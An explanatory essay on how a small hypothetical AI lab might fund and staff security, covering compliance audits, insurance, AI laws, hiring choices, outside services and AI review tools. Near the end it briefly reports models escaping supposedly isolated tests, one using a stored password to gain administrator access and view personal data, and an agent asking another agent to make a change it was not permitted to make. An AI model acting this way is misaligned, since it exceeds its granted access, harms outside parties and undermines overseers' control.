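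In March 2026, an anonymous writer made much more serious accusations against Delve, a startup that automates the compliance work for these reports. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they had met all of them. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, disputed the claims and said its reports resembled one another because they followed standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

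The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a post on a compliance vendor's blog, puts the price of some packages at only $6,000 to $15,000. A low price isn't proof of wrongdoing, but it shows why a startup with a sale waiting might not ask many questions. A lab is still responsible for its customers' data after it buys a report, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the liability.

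In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) sees the affair as evidence of a gap between what a supplier claims in its documents and what it does. Delve disputes the accusations, so they are a shaky basis for such a general conclusion. Firmer evidence comes from payment-card security, where researchers tested the scanning tools that help decide whether a business meets the card industry's standard. Some tools failed to detect known flaws consistently, and Mitch and colleagues note that businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates as a result.

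An honest Type II report is still worth having, because the lab has to follow its own rules for months and keep records showing that it did. A customer should read which systems the audit covered and where the auditor found exceptions, and ask separately for penetration test results.

### Investors and insurers

Investors usually question a lab in private. They might ask who can access the weights, whether customers have reported any incidents, and whether the lab has a SOC 2 report or plans to get one. They have good reason to ask, since a theft could destroy the value of their shares, but they have no more reason than the founders to consider losses to strangers.

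A fund that owns parts of several AI companies has slightly more reason to care about a lab's security. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole industry, including companies with safer plants. If a breach at one lab frightened customers away from other small AI companies, the fund would lose money on its other investments too.

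Insurers could do more, because they can charge a lab for other people's losses through the premium on a liability policy. Suppose the law made the hypothetical lab pay the full $20 million, and an insurer set the premium equal to its expected loss. The premium would be $2.2 million a year without the security programme and $550,000 with it. The lab would save $1.65 million on insurance by spending $0.6 million on security, so even founders who cared only about money would buy the programme.

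An insurance policy pays only up to a limit, and people outside the lab often can't prove which company's breach harmed them. If a lab with $5 million in the bank owes $20 million, most of what it owes its victims will go unpaid unless it has insurance. Insurers usually ask applicants about measures such as two-factor login and backups, but they can't price the risk accurately without a way to check the answers.

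Some insurers now refuse to cover any harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues think independent audits could persuade them to offer cover and give better terms to companies that pass. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have a stake in the idea. The approach is probably more practical for large developers than for a lab of 25 people, because a thorough audit could cost more than a small lab would save on its premium.

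### Labs that test other companies' models

Some small labs test models that larger developers haven't released. If a breach at a tester exposed such a model, the developer and the public would bear most of the loss, while the tester might lose little except its reputation and future work. Unlike the public, though, the developer can protect itself before it shares anything.

Meta let researchers request the weights of its first Llama model, and within a couple of weeks somebody had published them for anyone to download. Ladish thought a leak was quite likely once thousands of people had access. A developer that shares a model with five testers takes a much smaller risk, but each tester still adds people and machines that the developer doesn't control.

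Most developers deal with this by sharing very little. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside testers get only an ordinary user's access, so they can send the model questions but can't handle its weights. A few get more under individually negotiated contracts. Those contracts could require a small tester to have excellent security, but their terms are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell how many do.

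Testers who can only ask a model questions may miss problems that would show up in its internal workings or the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access, for example by letting a few of them examine sensitive material at the developer's offices. That would allow better tests without sending a copy of the weights to a company with no security staff.

### What the law asks of small labs

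The main AI laws base most of their security duties on revenue or on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The invented lab's run probably took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a rough estimate based on Arcee's Trinity Large, which cost a similar amount of money. Arcee trained that model on 2,048 GPUs, reportedly for 33 days. The estimate assumes that each GPU performed about 500 trillion useful operations a second, which is a guess.

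| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do about security | What it asks of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a plan that covers securing unreleased weights | Above 10^26 operations, a short report with each new model and reports of serious incidents; otherwise nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Publish their cybersecurity practices | Above 10^26 operations, lighter transparency duties |
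| Illinois's SB 315 | Above $500 million in yearly revenue | Annual audits from 2028 | No annual audit |
| The EU's AI Act and its code for general-purpose AI | In general, above 10^25 operations | Protect the model and the machines that hold it | No specific duty to secure weights |

The invented lab is below every threshold in the table. To reach 10^26 operations, it would need a training run over 30 times larger, which would cost about $500 million at the same price per operation. But a model trained with about three times as much compute could cross the European threshold. The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself would require the lab to protect such a model.

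A well-funded lab with few customers could pass California's computing threshold long before it had $500 million in revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it would then have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the theft of its weights would count as one only if it led to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. If a foreign state stole the lab's best model and no such harm followed, this law would not require the lab to tell anyone.

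New York's law became more like California's before it took effect. The governor signed amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definitions in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* use the same figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers first defined large developers by their computing and later by their revenue. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes.

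Privacy laws apply to much smaller companies. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has no minimum company size, and its fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the invented lab's pilot customers send it Europeans' personal data, it must protect that data from the first file. So the law, like the customers, gives a small lab more reason to protect other people's files than its own model.

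### Whether security duties should cover small labs

California's legislators knowingly left a gap in their law to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They wrote that these companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need more legislation.

Mitch and colleagues sketched a system that would cover much more. Developers above 10^26 operations would have to defend themselves against states. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would have to write a security plan, meet a set of baseline standards and have a yearly audit. Even developers below 10^23 would have to register their models, meet the baseline and certify that they had done so.

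The invented lab would fall in the middle group. The RAND team suggests that the baseline could roughly match security level 3, which is a lot to ask of a lab still aiming for level 2.

Their own research found that many firms, especially startups with fewer than 50 employees, say the security rules for American defence work make it hard to enter the market, and that some stay away altogether. It also found that small healthcare providers have struggled to complete the risk assessments required by law. Security also costs small companies more per employee. The $0.6 million programme would cost the invented lab $24,000 per employee now, but $4,000 once it had 150 people. A strict rule could therefore reduce competition for large AI companies as well as protect them from theft.

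Supporters of broader duties can answer that one company's poor security may endanger others in its industry. A badly protected electricity company can threaten a whole grid, and the attacks on Fireworks and Context.ai show that AI companies depend on each other too. A shared rule also makes spending on security less of a competitive disadvantage, because a lab's rivals must also pay for it.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%. If the two pilot customers paid the invented lab $1 million a year, the maximum fine would be $20,000, much less than the cost of the baseline, so the regulator would have to rely on publicity or on suspending the lab's work. It would also need enough inspectors. The American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but the responsible office at one point had only 60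 investigators. Self-certification is cheaper, but the audits of defence contractors showed that it can be unreliable.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which kind of regulation produces the best security, because there is little public data. The burden on small firms is better documented than the benefit of regulating all of them, so there isn't yet a good case for imposing the full set of duties on every small lab. Free advice and templates would make a few basic duties easier to meet, and American agencies already provide both to small businesses under other security rules.

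A more promising approach would base the stricter duties on what a lab holds. The American security rules for chemical sites, whose legal authority expired in 2023, applied to sites with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals and let owners choose how to meet the security goals. A similar rule for AI could cover a five-person lab that keeps another developer's unreleased weights and exempt a 200-person company that builds on someone else's model and stores no customer data.

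## Generalists, specialists and outside help

A small lab that decides to pay for security can usually afford only one or two people. It can hire a generalist, who covers many areas well enough, including laptops, access control, suppliers and incidents. It can hire a specialist, who has deep skill in one area, such as detecting intruders or securing cloud machines. Or it can give the job to an engineer who already runs its computers. Whichever it chooses, it will probably have to buy some outside help.

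### The case for a generalist

Most security gaps at a young lab are in ordinary work, such as setting up laptops, closing the accounts of people who leave, replacing old keys and answering customers' questions. None of this takes rare skill, but one person has to do all of it. A lab that protects its cluster well but neglects email still leaves intruders an easy way in.

Laura Bell makes a similar argument in Holloway's *Growing a Security Team*, a chapter of a book for startups. She describes five types of security worker:

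- executives, who run large programmes and report to boards
- risk and governance specialists, who write policies and prepare for audits
- engineers, who build and configure defences
- analysts, who watch alerts and do the daily routine
- offensive specialists, who attack the company's own systems to find flaws

Bell thinks a young company rarely needs any of these full time but often needs several of them part time. Part-time experts are hard to find and to manage, so she recommends a hybrid, someone who knows enough to get a security programme running and can grow with the job.

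She also cares a lot about personality. The first hire should be able to explain a problem to engineers, directors and customers, stay calm about risk, and be willing to do routine jobs. There will be more work than one person can do, so much of the job is persuading colleagues to help. Even a brilliant engineer can't protect an AI lab's weights without their cooperation. For example, the hire might have to convince researchers who have always opened the newest weights whenever they liked to start asking first.

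Rami McCarthy warns in *10 Things Your First Security Hire Shouldn't Do* (ramimac.me, 2024) that people who work alone on security tend to favour the area they came from, often the security of the product's code. He thinks most startups would reduce their risk more by giving staff logins that fake websites can't steal. The rest of his list is mainly about not wasting one person's time.

| What to avoid | What to do instead |
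|---|---|
| Offering the public rewards for finding flaws | Publish a way to report flaws, and later invite a few trusted researchers |
| Spending time attacking the company's own systems | Pay for a professional test within the first year |
| Writing special training courses | Rely on everyday contact with colleagues |
| Routine work that mostly produces long lists of problems | Run a few reliable checks and automate the paperwork |
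| Pushing aside the people who did security before | Find out what they did and why |
| Working in silence | Tell managers and colleagues about plans, successes and interesting flaws |
| Being too busy to plan the next hire | Agree early with the founders on when a second person will join |
| Fighting every fire | Write lesser problems down and ask what would change if they waited |
| Ignoring whole areas of security | Do a little in each |
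| Starting big engineering projects | Get enough staff or partners first, if a project is really necessary |

Some of this needs adjusting for an AI lab. A lab can reasonably leave an untidy permission until next month, but not a leaked key, since in the cases Wiz traced, thieves tested the keys within 30 minutes. A lab with a valuable model may also need a big engineering project, such as moving the weights to machines that very few people and programs can reach. McCarthy makes an exception for a critical risk specific to the company, but he wants more people for it. For this project, at least one of them would have to know how such machines work.

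### The case for a specialist

Unlike an office network, a training cluster may contain thousands of processors, many programs with their own credentials, and shared storage that researchers need to read quickly. A generalist who manages laptops well may not know which of those programs can copy the model weights.

Developers of code-writing models commonly tested them by running the code they produced. In March 2022, DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that she thought the standard way of doing this isolated the code poorly, and that she didn't want a new model running arbitrary code with network access. Someone who had only worked in ordinary office security might not have known about this kind of test. Four years later, OpenAI's models escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broke into Hugging Face.

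Detecting a skilled intruder also takes specialist expertise. Ladish explained to Filan that an attacker with full control of a computer can switch off the software meant to detect intrusions. A generalist monitoring that computer may then see no sign of a problem, and finding the attacker may require a forensic laboratory.

Insider risk requires a different kind of judgement. A researcher who downloads 300 gigabytes on a Friday night may be stealing the model or working to a deadline. Whoever looks into it has to know what normal research looks like, what evidence to keep, and how to ask about the download without accusing an honest colleague.

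In each case, the generalist may not see what is missing. Ladish's rough guess was that a typical company's security staff could get a large AI company about 20% of the way to keeping out the strongest states, and Google's best people could get it about 70% of the way. He thought the last 30% would need new research. He also said money alone wouldn't be enough, because a company has to know how to recognise the right people.

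That last point can also favour a generalist at a small lab, because founders who have never worked in security are poorly placed to judge a specialist. They may find it easier to hire a generalist who can later help them choose one. Ladish's percentages also concern a level of defence that a small lab can't reach. What a typical company's staff know is much more useful for stopping ordinary criminals.

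Suppose the invented lab has none of the basics in place and can hire one person for $300,000 a year, including employment costs. A generalist would cut every expected loss on its list by 40%. A specialist in cloud infrastructure would cut the expected loss from weight theft by 60%, from misuse of rented computing power by 50% and from code theft by 30%, but would leave the rest unchanged. These percentages are guesses.

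| Assumption about the lab's losses | Generalist prevents each year | Specialist prevents each year |
|---|---|---|
| As the founders estimated | $342,000 | $347,500 |
| The same, but counting customers' losses too | $422,000 | $347,500 |
| Risk to the weights is a tenth of the estimate | $180,000 | $104,500 |
| Risk to the weights is ten times the estimate | $1,962,000 | $2,777,500 |

By the founders' estimates, the generalist and the specialist are almost equally useful. The specialist is clearly better only if the weights are in much more danger than the founders think. The lab still hasn't compared its model with the free ones, so the generalist is the safer choice. If the weights are worth little to a thief, neither person would prevent enough losses to cover a $300,000 salary, and the lab should look for something cheaper.

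### An infrastructure engineer who also does security

In Anthropic's early days, DasSarma looked after both its security and its computing infrastructure. She had previously been a system administrator for university research teams and a data engineer at technology companies.

Infrastructure and security jobs overlap more than their titles suggest. DasSarma described how engineers package a program with everything it needs to run on any machine. With some extra care, the same package can limit what the program can access. The person who builds a cluster also knows which programs use which keys, which would take an outsider months to learn.

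But the jobs can also conflict. When a training run is late, the engineer who wants to start it is also the person who should insist on restricting access to the output first. Nobody checks her work, and she has access to everything. She may also run out of time. In an earlier job at an American biotechnology centre, DasSarma spent several months on an operating-system upgrade that had broken the way machines looked up their users, and she hadn't solved the problem when she left. An engineer with two jobs could lose months of security work to one problem like that.

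Bell thinks promoting someone from inside makes sense for many companies at this stage, because an insider knows the systems and the culture. But she warns founders that they will then have to fill that person's old job, and that they shouldn't promote from inside just to pay less, because trained security people easily find work elsewhere. She also advises interviewing the candidate properly, since enthusiasm is easy to mistake for ability.

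Diverting an engineer to security could hurt an AI lab more than it would most companies. DasSarma said that experiments with large models were often simple in concept but took enormous engineering effort to run, and that too few people in AI safety could do that engineering. If one of those people spends half her week on security, every researcher who depends on her may slow down.

### How Anthropic's team grew

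Ladish said in April 2024 that Anthropic's security team had grown to 30 people from two when he joined. He didn't say when he joined, so the figures don't show how fast the team grew.

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer (CISO) in April 2023. He had spent more than a decade at Google, where he last led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, according to his Databricks conference biography, *Jason Clinton*. Around the end of that year, when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, he ran what VentureBeat called a "small team". He was one of only three senior leaders reporting to the chief executive, and he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one file, the weights of the company's model.

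Anthropic had 30 security staff in April 2024, a tenth of the company if it still had 300 employees. It was growing, so the true share was probably somewhat lower. At the same rate, the invented lab would have up to 15 security staff when it reaches 150 people, far more than its expected losses could justify. Anthropic, by contrast, had raised over $7 billion by the end of 2023 and was worried about attacks by states.

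Even 30 people weren't enough for very strong defences. In April 2024, Ladish's impression was that the leading AI companies were between RAND's second and third security levels, and he expected Anthropic to reach the third that year. A founder with one or two security staff shouldn't promise a customer the third level.

Clinton's last job at Google was fairly specialised, but at Anthropic he worked as a generalist, covering detection, compliance, physical security, engineering and office IT. He told VentureBeat that AI security experts didn't exist, so he looked for excellent security engineers who learned fast. A small lab that insists on experience in AI security may find no one to hire, although more people have that experience now than in 2023.

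Anthropic seems to have specialised later, as it grew. In March 2025, it said it would build an in-house team with expertise in incident response and in persistent, well-resourced attackers, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. It had employed security staff for years, so this was presumably a new unit. Clinton later became deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who came from Netflix, and The Stack reported that the company was recruiting for cloud and container security.

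Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees by the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, apparently the company's own guide for job applicants, described nine security teams in April 2026. One managed identities and secrets, another built the systems that collect and search security records, and two worked on hardware and operating systems.

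A more recent headcount for the whole security team is hard to find, as are comparable figures for other labs, so outsiders can't say whether Anthropic's growth was typical. Its specialists also still have work to do. The company disclosed when it filed to go public that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026)).

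### Hires that go wrong

A lab's only security employee can end up never able to take a holiday. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Allowing for six weeks a year of holiday and illness, that is 21% of the year. To have someone on duty at all times, a lab would need about five security employees, a fifth of the staff at a company of 25.

McCarthy mentions the "lottery factor", the risk that a project stops because the one person who understands it has left. He thinks big solo engineering projects increase this risk. The lab can reduce it by choosing a deputy who can cut off access and by keeping written instructions that the deputy has tried. A good test is to send the security person on holiday for a week without a laptop and see which questions nobody else can answer.

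Some founders hire a CISO, give that person no engineers, and assume they have solved the problem. Bell notes that executives from large companies may struggle without the teams, budgets and tools they are used to. The lab may get a sensible three-year strategy but still have nobody to close old accounts. Senior people are also expensive. An advertisement for Anthropic's *Security Engineer Lead*, which requires at least eight years' experience, offers $320,000 to $405,000 a year. That is between 53% and 68% of the invented lab's $0.6 million programme, before any other costs.

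It is also easy to mistake a compliance hire for a security hire, especially when a large customer is waiting for an audit report. Bell values people with this background, particularly in health, finance and government work, because they are thorough and make sure a company meets its obligations. But she warns that they may have less practical skill in putting defences in place. After six months, the lab could have a folder of excellent policies and the same 12 people who can open the weights. McCarthy suggests automating the collection of audit evidence or buying a platform that does it, which leaves the salary free for someone who can change the systems. (The accusations against Delve are a reason to choose that platform carefully.)

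Bell writes that leaving a job unfilled is better than hiring the wrong person. This is good advice for a stable company, but the invented lab will add about ten people a month while the job is open. It can follow the advice only if somebody else keeps up with basic security work in the meantime.

### What a lab can buy

Outside firms can do much of this work. The prices below are guesses for a lab of 25 to 60 people, and real quotes could easily be half or twice as much.

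| Service | What the lab gets | Price a year | What the lab still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional CISO, two days a month | Priorities, help with customers' questions, a second opinion on candidates | ≈$72,000 | Carry out the advice |
| Managed monitoring | Someone who looks at alerts from laptops, logins and cloud accounts day and night | ≈$60,000 | Explain what is normal, and answer the phone |
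| Two outside tests | A list of the holes a capable professional found | ≈$60,000 | Fix them |
| Incident-response retainer | Experts who have agreed in advance to help within hours of a breach | ≈$25,000 | Keep the logs they will need, and make the decisions |

Together these cost about $217,000, or roughly two thirds of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement. McCarthy put the price of a professional test at $10,000 to $20,000 in 2024, so $30,000 for each one may be too high, although a training cluster has more to test than an ordinary website.

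For most small labs, managed monitoring is probably the best bargain, because one or two employees can't provide the same service. An incident-response retainer is easy to postpone because it goes unused in years without a breach. But when a breach happens, a lab without a retainer has to find experts and negotiate a contract while the intruder is still in its systems.

Lack of time is itself a good reason to buy rather than build. When DasSarma helped set up a separate computing cluster for academic researchers, she and her colleagues first tried to buy the parts and assemble it themselves. They ran into technical problems, including racks of the wrong width, and decided it was better to pay a firm to assemble future machines. Founders who build their own monitoring system may reach a similar conclusion.

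Outside help can't replace the founders' authority, however. A consultant can recommend that eight researchers lose direct access to the weights, but only the founders can insist on it. Bell advises founders to support the security lead in public and to listen when that person brings bad news. If the founders don't follow the rule about security keys, everyone else will soon find reasons not to follow it either.

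Outsiders also don't know the lab's systems. A monitoring firm might notice a large transfer at two in the morning without knowing whether it is a theft or the nightly backup, so it has to phone someone who does. A tester with two weeks may never learn about a token that an administrator created in 2024 and forgot. A token that old contributed to the trouble at Zeabur.

Suppliers also make mistakes. In its filing, Anthropic said that an outside testing partner had left internet access on during cybersecurity tests, despite instructions to turn it off. Four of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems outside the test, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and looked at an individual's personal data. A lab that hires outside testers should have one of its own engineers check the important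 settings before the test begins.

### How much specialist work AI tools now do

AI tools might let a generalist do some of the work that used to need a specialist. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes how far this has gone at Anthropic, where AI writes about 80% of the code.

One of Anthropic's first tools reads the design of a new project, compares it with a catalogue of known attack methods, and suggests ways to reduce the risks. Clinton wrote that it saved the team that reviews applications most of its time. Once that team trusted the tool's assessments, it let other teams approve their own projects if the tool rated the risk low enough.

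Other AI agents review each code change, each looking for a narrow range of problems. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. When an alarm goes off, an agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes up what happened, and sometimes drafts a fix.

Humans still review Anthropic's most critical code, and outside testers still attack its major new products. During a new AI reviewer's trial period, people approve its comments and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. After the trial, people check a sample of its decisions.

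The agent that investigates incidents had no permission to change code. After an upgrade, it messaged another agent that had permission and requested the repair, but a human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on instructions to the agent.

Anthropic sells these tools, and Clinton gave no figures for the flaws they miss or the false alarms they raise. More comments don't prove that the code is safer. He also estimated that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, so about two thirds would have got through. Independent measurements of how well such tools replace security staff are hard to find.

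Other evidence suggests that AI is much better at finding problems than at fixing them. Anthropic (2026) said in October that organisations with early access to its strongest models had found many software flaws, but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Its new programme for power grids and water systems provides on-site engineers as well as the models. In 2024, Ladish said that defenders would also be able to use AI to find flaws but would still have to install the fixes, which is difficult when a change to one program breaks another.

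Unlike Anthropic, a small lab has no team of reviewers whose time an AI tool could save, so the tool would mostly do reviews that nobody was doing before. This favours hiring a generalist, who can use the tool to read code and logs outside their own area but must know enough to spot wrong answers that sound confident. The tools also create some extra work, because each agent needs its own login, limited permissions and a record of what it does.

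AI tools help much less with the rest of the specialist's job. An agent can report that a researcher copied 300 gigabytes, but someone at the lab has to talk to the researcher. Anthropic has some of the best AI tools available and has still advertised for experienced security engineers at very high salaries.

### A hiring order for the invented lab

With 25 people, the lab should have its infrastructure engineer spend half her week on security and choose a colleague as her deputy. It should also buy the four outside services and start looking for a generalist at once. Half of the engineer's time costs about $138,000 a year, which brings the total to $355,000. To pay for itself, the whole arrangement would have to prevent about 42% of the lab's own expected losses. If that looks like too much, the fractional CISO is the easiest service to drop.

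If the search takes five months, the generalist will arrive when the lab has between 53 and 77 people, depending on how it grows. So the lab should have its first full-time security employee at about 60 people. This person takes over laptops, accounts, suppliers and customers' questions, while the infrastructure engineer remains responsible for the cluster's security. Each can then cover for the other during holidays.

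When the lab reaches 150 people, it could hire a specialist in cloud infrastructure. On the earlier figures, the specialist would prevent only about $209,000 of losses a year, because the generalist would already have removed part of the risk. The risk to the weights, code and computing power would have to be about 44% greater to justify a $300,000 salary. That seems likely if the lab has trained a more valuable model by then, but not if free models have caught up. In that case, the second post should go to someone who can look after 150 laptops and share the routine work.

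The order changes if one threat is much greater than the others.

| Staff | No threat stands out | Mainly a state | Mainly an insider | Mainly a criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Infrastructure engineer half time, plus outside services | A fractional CISO who has defended against states; fewer dangerous things to hold | Two people to approve access to the weights; an outsider who reviews the administrators' logs | Monitoring and the retainer before anything else; tested backups |
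| 60 | Generalist | Infrastructure specialist, with a generalist soon after | Generalist with experience in logins and access | Generalist |
| 150 | Infrastructure specialist, if the model is worth it | Full-time head of security and a detection engineer | Someone who can investigate, with a lawyer on call | Detection and response engineer |

If the lab mainly fears a state, it should hire the infrastructure specialist first, because isolating the weights takes longest and a generalist probably couldn't do it alone. Even with these people, the lab would be wise to refuse files and models that a state would badly want.

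A state might also work through people inside the lab. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that attackers could apply for jobs under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A lab that worries about states should therefore also adopt the cheap measures in the insider column.

A lab can take its first steps against insider threats without hiring anyone. The infrastructure engineer can open everything, so a second person should approve her access to the weights, and someone outside her team should read the administrator logs. These checks also protect her, because if a file goes missing, she can show that she didn't take it. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it would set permissions by role, and a company of 25 can do a simple version of this. Hiring a dedicated investigator makes sense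 only once the lab has too many people for the founders to know personally.

If the main threat is a criminal group, the lab needs to react quickly at night and at weekends, so it buys monitoring before it hires anyone. It adds a detection engineer at 150 people because by then it will have hundreds of machines and accounts, and an outside firm will struggle to tell which alerts matter. The infrastructure specialist can wait, unless the criminals have shown an interest in the model itself.
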